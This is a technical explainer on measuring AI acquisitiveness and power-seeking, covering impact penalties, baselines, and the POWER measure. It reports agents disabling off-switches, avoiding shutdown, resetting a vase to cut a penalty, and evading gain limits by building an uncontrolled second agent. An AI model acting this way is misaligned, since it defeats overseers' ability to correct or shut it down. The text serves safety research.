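Relative reachability as published gives the hoarder a score of zero when the 12-crate agent's state is the baseline, because the hoarder has lost no end states. Reversing the sign inside the formula, so that max(d, 0) becomes max(−d, 0), makes it score accumulation instead. Swapping the two states is equivalent. The hoarder has gained two of the four end states, so it scores 0.5. The average gain over all three levels of demand is slightly lower, about 0.44, because on the busiest days eight leftover crates buy only one machine.

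The average must cover only the end states. If it covered every state of the warehouse, "exactly two crates on the floor" would count as a state the hoarder can no longer reach, unless it can throw crates away. That would be correct, but it wouldn't help determine whether the agent is acquisitive.

Attainable utility needs no such reversal, since it penalizes absolute changes, which include gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that avoids being switched off has lost nothing and has become better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would leave it free to resist correction. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment where agents could disable their off-switch. With doing nothing as the baseline, agents penalized for losses disabled it and agents penalized for absolute changes did not, whether the penalty used relative reachability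 or discounted attainable utility. In the corresponding test by Turner and colleagues, relative reachability and a losses-only version of their own method also failed.

But an absolute change counts losses as well as gains, so an agent that wrecks the trading counter would get a high score, as would one that hoards crates. To measure acquisitiveness, it is better to use the gains as the score and report the losses in a separate column. Subtracting the losses from the gains would make an agent that gained a machine and destroyed something of equal value appear to have acquired nothing.

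Attainable utility also depends on when it is measured, because the best policy for an auxiliary goal may abandon the task. In the warehouse, deliveries happen automatically. If the agent could turn customers away, then before delivery 12 crates would put two machines within reach, and 20 crates would add the licence. The agents would then differ by one reachable end state instead of two, and the 12-crate agent would look well supplied because the measurement would count crates it was about to deliver.

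### What three gridworlds show about baselines

Every score in this family is a difference from a baseline, usually the starting state, inaction or stepwise inaction. Krakovna and colleagues tested all three in *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds, scaled so that 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is the behaviour the test is designed to detect.

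In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, and the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square. It can get there just as fast without touching the dish. Under the starting-state baseline, agents with a relative-reachability or attainable-utility penalty took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. Once the person eats the dish, every state that contains it becomes unreachable, and this baseline penalizes the agent for the loss. Agents with the same penalties but either of the other two baselines scored near 1.

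In the vase world, a vase on the belt will fall and break unless the agent lifts it off, and the agent is rewarded for doing so. With the inaction baseline and a discounted relative-reachability penalty, the agent collected its reward, then put the vase back to lower its penalty, and scored 0. With the stepwise baseline, the agent did well under every penalty.

The box world tests the measure more than the baseline. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the short route and push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. Both pushes make the starting arrangement unreachable, so unreachability is 1 either way. Agents with that penalty took the short route, whatever the baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility differ between the two pushes, and agents with those penalties took the longer route.

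The same faults can distort an agent's score when it is measured after training. If the baseline is the starting state, crates that a colleague drops off count as a gain. If the baseline is inaction and holdings are measured only once, at the end of the year, an agent that hoards all year and clears the floor the night before appears not to have hoarded.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a car whose driver does nothing will probably crash. Almost any behaviour would be an improvement on that baseline.

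### Random goals in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect. The agent might wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a pacing human, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or stop a pallet that was on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 points for causing the side effect, but it could not see the deduction.

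The experimenters deliberately used meaningless auxiliary goals. In each trial they drew 30 of them by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1. They set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. An ordinary learner failed three of the five tests. A version that learned the penalty by trial and error passed all but the off-switch test, and a version that could also simulate nine steps ahead passed all five. When the experimenters varied the number of random goals, five were enough. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a less formal account of the same work, adds that using few goals hurt performance most in the crate world, which had many more states than the others. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later needed only one random goal for a much larger game.

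Turner and colleagues attribute the small number of goals needed to a correlation between goals. Losing the use of a crate, or being switched off, makes most goals harder at once, so almost any goal can be used to detect it. Similarly, if each goal in the warehouse assigns an independent random number to each end state, the hoarder's extra crates help unless "nothing" is the best of its three reachable end states, so they help with two goals in three. The chance that none of five random goals would reveal the hoard is therefore 1 in 243. But five goals would give a much less reliable estimate of the hoard's size, because the gain differs from goal to goal.

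The off-switch failure matters most for measuring acquisitiveness. In that world the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. For an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. The no-op is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because an agent that is good at this goal would wait one step and then disable the switch. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is only 1 even though staying on is worth 250.

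Acquisitions have the same problem. If an agent can buy a machine today or tomorrow, buying it today improves its prospects by only one day's use. In an open market, the gain from each purchase is therefore almost nothing when measured one step at a time, even if the agent accumulates a great deal. Turner and colleagues deal with this by extending the no-op, comparing acting and then waiting several steps with waiting throughout, so that the agent in the second case can't catch up by buying the machine during those steps. Simulated continuations like these are called *rollouts*.

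Lindner and colleagues object that rolling out with no-ops produces odd predictions, such as an agent that jumps and then can't prepare to land. They suggest using the agent's current policy instead. This is easy when the agent is already trained, and the rollouts are more relevant because they show what that particular agent goes on to do with what it has just gained.

### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Their method adds a reward for being able to do such later tasks. Each future task is to reach one goal state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The value of a task from state s is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed. Apart from a constant, the extra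 reward is the average reachability of all states from s. Over the four end states, without discounting, this average is 0.25 for the agent with two crates and 0.75 for the agent with ten.

An agent trained on this reward has a motive to keep things for later. In the sushi world it takes the dish, because future tasks that involve sushi are impossible once someone has eaten it. To remove this motive, the method adds a filter. A reference agent follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode. Both agents then set off for the future goal, and the reward comes only when both have arrived:

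$$V_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big].$$

If the agent or the reference agent reaches the goal first, it has to wait for the other. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, the agent earns nothing for reaching it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world this gives the agent no reason to depart from the baseline except to do its task, and that the incentives match those of relative reachability.

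The table gives the number of unwanted acts per episode, averaged over the last 1,000 episodes and ten random seeds. The reversibility reward is an older alternative that rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. The last column covers a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects two coins and may jam two boxes against walls on the way.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins |
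|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unfiltered version is the useful one for measuring acquisitiveness, even though only the filtered version has a row with no failures. Taking food from a person to keep one's options open is a small act of acquisition, and the filter is designed to give no credit for it. With the 12-crate agent as the reference, the filtered score is 0.25 for both ten crates and two, because the reference agent never goes to the machines. A tester should therefore compute the unfiltered value for both agents and subtract.

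Part of the filter's design is worth keeping, however. In a world with chance events, Krakovna and colleagues argue for comparing the agent with a reference that meets the same events, which in a simulator means using the same random seed. Otherwise, a difference in luck can be scored as a gain. Suppose a tester compared the 20-crate agent with an exact copy of itself on a different day. Sometimes the original would have enough crates for two machines when the copy did not. If the tester counted only gains, the average score would be about 0.05, even though the agents are identical. If both faced the same demand, the score would be zero.

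### The case against stepwise comparison

The future-task method runs its baseline from the beginning of the episode because of a flaw in the stepwise version. Suppose an agent has to leave the house to go to a shop, and opening the front door lets in wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise method with rollouts penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout shows the vase breaking. The agent gets this penalty even if it then closes the door. Once the door is open, doing nothing results in a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. A baseline from the beginning of the episode compares the agent with one that never left the house, so the broken vase continues to count.

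Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020) in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, traces the flaw to a conflict between two aims. A baseline that discourages the agent from undoing its own work, as with the rescued vase, also gives it no reason to clean up any mess it makes. She prefers to run the baseline from the start and have the task reward cover every state in which the vase is safe, not just the act of lifting it, so that the agent has a reason to keep the vase safe. Lindner and colleagues doubt this solution, partly because an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They consider the problem unsolved.

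Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a task reward. This would be a bad choice for measuring acquisitiveness, because a warehouse agent earns a reward with every sale, and each restart would make its existing stockpile part of the baseline.

### Slow accumulation

Suppose an agent buys one crate a day for 15 days and sells none. Each day, the tester records which end states the agent could reach with the crates it has, without buying more. The fifth, tenth and fifteenth crates each add one end state, and the others add none.

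| Baseline | Gain recorded for one crate a day | After day 15, with no more purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Climbs to 0.75 by day 15, including any crates from other people | Stays at 0.75 |
| Inaction from the start | Climbs to 0.75 by day 15, excluding crates that would have come anyway | Stays at 0.75 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.25 on days 5, 10 and 15, otherwise 0 | 0 every day |

An alarm for single steps that score above 0.3 would catch an agent that buys all 15 crates at once but miss this one, whose stepwise score averages only 0.05 a day. Adding up the steps recovers the 0.75, provided that gains and losses keep their signs. Summing absolute changes instead would give a total score of 5 to an agent that buys and discards its fifth crate ten times, even though it ends with four crates.

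Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a tidier way to add up steps, which they take from earlier work by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and others. Let d_t be the distance from the baseline at step t, and score each step as γd_{t+1} − d_t. When one discounts these scores and adds them, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma d_{t+1}-d_t\big)=\gamma^T d_T-d_0.$$

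The agent and the baseline start in the same state, so d₀ is zero and only the final distance remains. Dividing the purchases into smaller steps can't lower the total, as long as γ is 1 or the number of steps is fixed. Because the intermediate distances cancel, the total misses anything the agent held along the way and then gave up, as any measurement taken only at the end would.

A standing order is harder to measure with stepwise comparison than a series of purchases. Suppose that on the first day the agent signs a contract for one crate a day, with no end date. Signing changes nothing on the floor that day, and afterwards each crate arrives whether or not the agent acts, so without rollouts the stepwise score stays at zero. A nine-day rollout includes nine crates, enough for one machine, and gives a score of 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues' version of the rollout covers all later steps,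 with weights that shrink by a factor of γ at each step, and gives about 0.29 at γ = 0.9. The true long-run figure is 0.75. If the agent lets the contract run on after the need for crates has passed, stepwise comparison records nothing, for the same reason that it misses the open door.

For an already trained agent, the better practice is to run the best available task policy from the start of the episode under the same demand and compare the two warehouses at several points. Over a long run, small differences can grow until the two warehouses have little in common. Lindner and colleagues, following an argument by Armstrong and Levinstein, suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories, which here means averaging over many paired runs.

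### Position, open doors and ownership

Reachability and attainable utility describe an agent's situation, of which holdings are only one part. A good location or an unlocked door can raise them, as can a pile of crates.

Suppose a forklift is in a corridor with five loading bays in a row, and γ_r = 0.9. The average reachability of the five bays is 0.88 from the middle bay and 0.82 from an end bay, even though the forklift owns nothing extra in the middle. Measuring absolute changes makes this sensitivity to position a bigger problem. If the forklift moves one bay to the side from the middle, it gets closer to two bays and further from three, and the average absolute change is 0.092. That is about a fifth of the score for the hoarder's eight extra crates at the same discount (0.45), for a move that on balance leaves the forklift slightly worse placed. Turner and colleagues observed the same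 effect in training, where low discount factors produced a substantial penalty for movement alone. *Attainable Utility Preservation* lists moving around and jostling objects as a secondary influence on the penalty, after real changes in what the agent can do.

Raising the discount factor γ_r toward 1 solves this problem, because a few steps more or less then make little difference. At γ_r = 1, every bay in the corridor counts equally from every position.

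Open doors survive that cure. Suppose the crate supplier stays open after delivery, so that either agent can spend its takings on more crates before it trades. Buying takes one extra step. The average reachability of the four end states, again at γ_r = 0.9, becomes:

| Crates left | Supplier closed | Supplier open |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.8325 |
| 10 | 0.675 | 0.8775 |

With the supplier closed, eight more crates add 0.45. Opening the supplier adds about 0.61 for an agent with two crates, even though the agent acquires nothing. It also reduces the difference between the agents to 0.045, or to zero without discounting. A tester who compared a prudent agent in an open market with a hoarder in a closed one would wrongly rank the prudent agent as more acquisitive.

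Money and an open shop are a form of power, and a measure of what an agent *could* do should include them. But acquisitiveness concerns what the agent gained or kept, and the agent didn't open the shop. Comparing the agent's run with a reference policy's run in the same environment removes access that someone else provided, because it is present in both runs. Access that the agent created itself remains, and some of it belongs in the score. An agent that unlocks every storeroom when its task needed one has acquired access, much as if it had taken permissions it didn't need.

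The comparison still barely detects the hoard when the market is open. Krakovna and colleagues note a related gap in their 2018 paper: reachability accounts for the time needed to reach a state but not the cost, and they suggest adding a cost term. In the open market, the agent with two crates needs 13 more for the licence and the agent with ten needs five. The difference in cost is 8 coins, exactly the amount the hoarder overspent. A simpler remedy is to let the auxiliary policies use only the stock on hand, as in the slow accumulation example, but then the tester has to decide what belongs to the agent before measuring anything.

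Ownership also excludes other people, which neither measure captures. If only one licence existed, an agent that could obtain it would score the same whether or not others could too. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead scores how well the humans in an environment can attain their goals. Computing reachability for both the agent and the people around it would show whether they lost options as the agent gained them.

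The theory of power-seeking has a similar gap. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that the theory's formal results depend on which states lead to which others, and support the conclusion that agents tend to avoid dead ends such as being shut down. The further claim that agents tend to accumulate resources is a conjecture that lacks an extended argument.

The scores don't always reflect how much an agent owns. Fifteen crates put all four end states within reach, so an agent with fifteen crates and an agent with fifteen thousand both score 1. An agent can also move its surplus to another agent. Naiff and Goel review Stuart Armstrong's argument that an agent with a limit on its own gains can get around it by building a second agent that it doesn't control and that has no such limit. If the warehouse agent shipped its spare crates to such an agent, its own reachability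 would stay at 0.25. The scores can also miss distant effects. In a comment on Vika's post, Alex Turner remarks that breaking vases on the other side of the planet would never show up in the agent's optimal values.

The result also depends on how the tester divides the world into states. If machines came in five colours and each colour counted as its own end state, there would be eight end states instead of four. The agent with two crates could reach one of them and the agent with ten could reach seven, so the gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 with the same number of crates. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* rejects goals that consist of a single state, partly because they work poorly when someone refines the model. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. Weights of a fifth for each colour would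 restore the 0.5, but someone who already knows that colour doesn't matter would have to supply them.

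## Estimating POWER, the average ability to achieve goals

An attainable-utility score depends on the few goals that the tester happens to pick. POWER, written in capitals to set it apart from the everyday word, averages over a whole distribution of goals instead. Turner and colleagues defined it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, starting from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state under a reward function measures how well an agent there could achieve one goal, so the average over many reward functions measures how well it could achieve goals in general:

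$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution from which the tester draws reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't affect it. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), or 9 at γ = 0.9. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this weighted sum into a weighted average. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and it converges as γ approaches 1, whereas the weighted sum usually grows without bound.

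Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At a dead end, the agent collects the same reward r at every step, so V* is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the normalising factor (1 − γ)/γ leaves r. The average of r is 1/2, so POWER at a dead end is 1/2.

Now let the agent either stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It will choose the better of the two rewards and collect it from the next step on, so POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. The larger draw is below x with probability x², which gives

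$$\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

With k lasting options, the same integral with xᵏ gives k/(k + 1).

An option is worth less if the agent can't keep it. In one state of Turner and colleagues' example, the agent can stay or visit a neighbouring state that it must leave immediately. The POWER of the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

### POWER in the warehouse

After a demand of 10, the 12-crate agent has two crates left and can reach one end state, while the 20-crate agent has ten left and can reach three. With independent uniform rewards on the end states, their POWER is 1/2 and 3/4, respectively. The discount factor does not affect these values because every end state is one step away and permanent.

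| Crates left | Reachable end states | POWER | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 0.50 | |
| 5 to 9 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 10 to 14 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 15 or more | 4 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Average reachability rises by 0.25 with each new end state, while POWER rises by less each time. A fourth option is the best one for only a quarter of goals, and even then it tends to be only slightly better than the next best. POWER is therefore poor at distinguishing a large hoard from an enormous one. No state's POWER can exceed the average, over goals, of the highest reward in any state, which is 0.8 for four end states, however many crates are on the floor.

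The 20-crate agent averages 0.73 over all three levels of demand, and the 12-crate agent stays at 0.50. With the 12-crate agent as the baseline, the 20-crate agent's score is 0.23.

### The estimator, step by step

Most environments have no neat formula like k/(k + 1), so the tester has to estimate the average by sampling.

1. Write down the states, the actions and the transition probabilities, and choose γ.
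2. Draw a reward function from 𝒟, which in the simplest case means one random number for each state.
3. Find the optimal value of every state by *value iteration*. Start with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly replace each V(s) with R(s) + γ max_a Σ p(z | s, a) V(z), where z runs over the possible next states.
4. For each state, subtract R(s) and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ.
5. Repeat from step 2 with new draws, and average the results for each state.

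Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Reducing that error to a hundredth of its initial size takes about 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99, so longer horizons require more computation.

Here are three draws for the warehouse after a demand of 10. Steps 3 and 4 produce the last two columns, which give the best reward within each agent's reach.

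| Draw | Nothing | One machine | Two machines | Licence | With 2 crates | With 10 crates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Average | | | | | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Estimates from three draws are not usually this close to the true values of 0.50 and 0.75. Using the same draws for both agents helps, because neither can then get a luckier set of rewards. Large environments require choosing the number of draws more carefully, and often replacing value iteration with a learned approximation.

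The result is a map of the environment, with one number per state, and the agent under test plays no part in it.

### Results from gridworlds

Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI applied this definition to gridworlds, using independent uniform rewards and value iteration. Gladstone later released the code as a toolkit called POWERplay.

On a 3×3 board, POWER is highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. An agent in the centre is at most two steps from any cell, while one in a corner may be four steps away. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, the k/(k + 1) rule gives the values. From a corner it can stay or move to two other cells, so k is 3 and POWER is 3/4. On an edge POWER is 4/5, and in the centre it is 5/6.

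Harris then estimated POWER in a maze. For a short-sighted agent, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. For a far-sighted agent, POWER differed between junctions. The far corner was at least ten steps from one junction, while no cell was more than seven steps from a more central one. As Harris raised the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99, POWER concentrated in fewer and fewer cells near the middle of the maze. It also concentrated this way on an irregular board of 220 cells.

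"Concentrated" describes relative POWER, and the absolute differences can be small. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01. On the 3×3 board, every cell's POWER approaches 0.9 as γ approaches 1. Harris's animation rescales the colours in each frame to that frame's lowest and highest values, so a bright centre may have only slightly higher POWER than the other cells. A tester should therefore report the POWER values as well as the animation.

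In these gridworlds, where the agent can stay in any cell, absolute POWER increases with the planning horizon. Harris adds that it always does, but in the state with the neighbour that the agent must leave at once, POWER falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

A high γ is usually better for scoring acquisitiveness. As with reachability, it makes the agent's position on the floor almost irrelevant, so the remaining differences in POWER are those the agent can't undo by walking back.

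POWERplay also covers some settings with two agents. When Harris gave a dominant AI agent and a human agent unrelated goals, they tended to compete over useful states. In one case, the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor by standing at the entrance, but this would also have limited the AI's own movements. The AI preferred to keep its own options open, though being able to trap the human still had some value to it.

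*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) cites POWERplay to support the statement that researchers have measured power-seeking at gridworld scale. These experiments measured how useful each state is to agents with randomly drawn goals. Determining whether a particular trained agent moves toward the useful states requires a separate measurement.

### Following POWER along a run

Once the map exists, the tester can make that measurement by running the agent, looking up the POWER of each state it visits, and plotting the values against time. Harris proposed this in reply to a reader who had asked about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Harris guessed that such an agent's POWER would rise as it gathered resources that would be equally useful for making thumbtacks, then fall as it used them to make paperclips until it had no other options left. Harris called this hypothetical and suggested testing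 it with several runs of an agent.

The table uses the warehouse as a first example. It assumes a demand of 10, a discount factor close to 1, rewards only in the end states, and a supplier who will sell any number of crates before demand appears.

| Moment | Buys 12 | Buys 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After buying, demand unknown | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| After delivery | 0.50 | 0.75 |
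| After the trade | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither curve has the predicted shape. Both agents start at the maximum, because an agent that can buy any number of crates can still reach every end state. Buying 20 crates is a step down, since it rules out the licence. The only rise, from 0.73 to 0.75, is due to luck, because demand might have been 12.

This follows from the definition. V*(s) − R(s) is γ times the value of the best next move, which is at least as good as the move the agent actually makes. If every state has the same average reward m, then for any action

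$$\text{POWER}(s)-m\;\ge\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{POWER}(s')-m\big],$$

where s′ is the next state. The part of POWER above m can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/γ per step on average. That allows 11 percent at γ = 0.9, 1 percent at γ = 0.99, and no growth at all in the limit. With a long enough horizon, anything the agent could do later is something it can already do now.

The reader who prompted Harris's conjecture had noticed the same oddity in humans, since a baby has more power than an adult if power means open options. Harris agreed and suggested checking this in a gridworld where the agent dies after a fixed number of turns.

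A fair test of the conjecture has to use a moderate discount factor, so that getting closer to options counts, or compute POWER from the stock on hand with further purchases ruled out. It also needs controls. An agent that wanders at random out of a dead end will pass through junctions too, so its POWER will rise even though it has no goal. And in a maze where every step can be retraced, an agent whose goal is the central cell should show a rise and no fall. With uniform rewards, the curve can't fall below 1/2, the value of a dead end, so it won't end at zero, although Harris's description implies that it will.

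Subtracting the baseline's curve from the agent's gives a safer score than the shape of a single curve. In the table, the differences are 0, 0.23, 0.25 and 0. A tester who compared each agent with its own starting state would get negative numbers for both, and would conclude that the hoarder had given up power.

How long a gap persists may also be informative. If the trading counter stayed open indefinitely, an agent that wanted machines would soon trade its crates, and its POWER would drop to 0.50. If the agent valued crates for their own sake, its POWER would stay at 0.75.

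### Which goals go into the average

Measuring POWER requires choosing a distribution 𝒟 over goals rather than specific goals, and the result depends on that choice. Turner and colleagues give an extreme example in which 𝒟 always rewards only one particular state. That state then has maximal POWER, even if it is a dead end.

Less extreme distributions also change the numbers. Tarsney distinguishes "easy to please" agents, for whom most outcomes are nearly as good as possible, from "hard to please" agents, for whom most are nearly worthless. In the warehouse, an easy-to-please goal might give a reward of 0 to one end state, picked at random, and 1 to the other three. A hard-to-please goal might give 1 to one random end state and 0 to the other three.

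| Distribution of goals | 1 end state | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Easy to please | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard to please | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

After a demand of 10, the hoarder's lead is 0.25 with uniform or easy-to-please goals, and 0.50 with hard-to-please ones. A second machine adds no value under easy-to-please goals, because an agent with two options can always avoid the one bad outcome.

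The order of the two agents never changes, because the 20-crate agent can reach every end state that the other can. Tarsney calls this *inclusion*, when one position offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and more.

Without inclusion, even the order of two positions can depend on 𝒟. In an example of Tarsney's, adapted here to four end states, one position lets an agent rule out any one end state, leaving the other three equally likely. A second position lets the agent raise any one end state's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. Under easy-to-please goals, the first position is worth 1 and the second 5/6. The order reverses under hard-to-please goals, where the first is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. With independent uniform rewards, both are worth exactly 0.6.

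Tarsney proves that this problem is general. We can't use any complete ranking of situations by power to predict which of two an agent is more likely to choose unless we know something about the distribution its goals are drawn from. The exception is a position of near-absolute power, from which the agent could bring about almost any outcome almost surely. Such a position ranks at or near the top whatever the distribution.

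A tester can first check whether one agent's options include the other's. If they do, 𝒟 affects only the size of the score, not its sign. If they don't, the tester should compute POWER under at least one distribution of goals that are easy to satisfy and one of goals that are hard to satisfy, and not rank the agents if the results disagree.

### When the agent can't find the best policy

For cases like the lottery ticket, where the agent can't realistically find the best policy, Turner and colleagues offer another version of POWER in an appendix. Their function pol takes a reward function and returns the policy the agent would actually use for it. They average the values of those policies instead of the optimal values.

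Their example has a left room with two possible endings and a right room with three. In the left room, half of the actions lead to each ending. In the right room, all but two of an astronomical number of actions lead to the same ending, and those two each lead to a different one. If rewards are uniform, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. Once it has learned everything except the two rare actions, it can choose among three endings, and its POWER is 3/4. With full knowledge, it can choose among all five, and its POWER is 5/6.

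The right room has more POWER as originally defined, 3/4 compared with 2/3 for the left room. But the left room is better for the agent that doesn't know the rare actions, whose POWER is 2/3 there and 1/2 in the right room. Similarly, in the warehouse, an agent that has never learned to use the trading counter has a POWER of 1/2 whether it holds two crates or two thousand.

To estimate this version, the tester gives the agent each sampled goal and records how well it does. This is feasible for an agent that accepts goals as instructions, but an agent trained on a single reward would need retraining for each goal, which also changes the agent. A low score is also ambiguous, because an agent that understands a goal but declines to pursue it scores the same as one that doesn't know how.

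Even an agent that plans perfectly may have good reason to pass up POWER. In the detour example, the state with less POWER is better for most goals. The state with more POWER gives access to a third lasting outcome, which raises the average over all goals, but that outcome is best for only one goal in three. For the rest, the agent does better by going straight to its preferred outcome. So an agent that takes the lower-POWER route hasn't necessarily shown restraint, which is one more reason to compare it with the best task policy.

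### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The POWER paper is better known for its theorems than for its measure. The theorems are about tendencies that hold for "most" reward functions. Reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way gives a list of reward functions. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many functions fit it as contradict it. For example, four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states of the warehouse in 24 ways. For an agent with fifteen crates, ending with nothing is best in 6 of them, and some trade is best in the other 18.

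Turner and colleagues prove three main results. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most distributions. Under further conditions on the environment's layout, an action that keeps more options open is optimal at least as often as one that keeps fewer open. Finally, agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in larger sets of lasting outcomes.

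The third result is the most directly relevant to safety, because shutdown is usually a single dead end in these models and agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, if a ghost on the left is about to catch the player, most reward functions favour going right, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring. The result doesn't cover the route an agent takes, so a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room for ever might still pass through it.

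These theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement of optimality. They show that the tendency to seek power depends instead on whether a decision procedure is *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing its objective can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. They apply the idea to learned policies in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

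Someone who only wants a score can also use the first theorem to check their code. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, reassigning them among states doesn't change their distribution, so the theorem's result holds in every case rather than in most. If the program's estimate of POWER is then lower for a state with more options, by more than sampling error can explain, the program has a bug.

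Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study how training affects power-seeking. They assume that an agent learns a goal drawn at random from all the goals under which its behaviour in training was optimal. The agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states it never visited in training.

The agent's training record doesn't constrain the rewards of those new states. So any goal that favours shutdown can be changed by swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. The new goal fits the training record equally well, but it favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least three in four when n is 3. The proof also requires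 a finite environment, rewards that are never negative, a high discount factor, and no way back from the new situation to any training state.

This suggests computing POWER over a different distribution, restricted to goals that fit how the agent behaved in training. If the trading counter was open in training and the agent still bought only 12 crates, goals that put a high value on machines are excluded. They all remain if the counter opened only after training. But restricting the distribution changes what POWER measures. If every remaining goal is best met by ending with nothing, ten crates give no more POWER than two, even though the agent could still trade the ten for two machines. The broad distribution is better for comparing what agents *could* do.

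### Objections from critics, including Turner

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks what we could learn about a given agent from a claim about most reward functions. An agent maximises its own reward function, so rearrangements of that function do not affect its decisions. The claim might instead be about agents that the designers could easily have built, but that would require evidence that small changes in design or training shuffle rewards between states roughly at random. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most rearrangements of these acts' moral values, helping does not rank highest, but that gives us no reason to expect harm from an ordinarily decent person.

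Krakovna and Kramar's result partly addresses this objection by replacing arbitrary goals with goals that fit the training record, but it still relies on a random draw from those goals. A tester can avoid the dispute by observing what the agent does. The objection does show, however, that POWER is not a forecast. For example, a POWER of 0.75 after buying 20 crates does not mean there is a 75 percent chance that an agent will buy them.

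Another of Thorstad's arguments affects the measure itself. It replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. If agents really would go in, the danger has an easy fix. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the other possible answer, that agents would treat all the dream states as much the same, which would mean that counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

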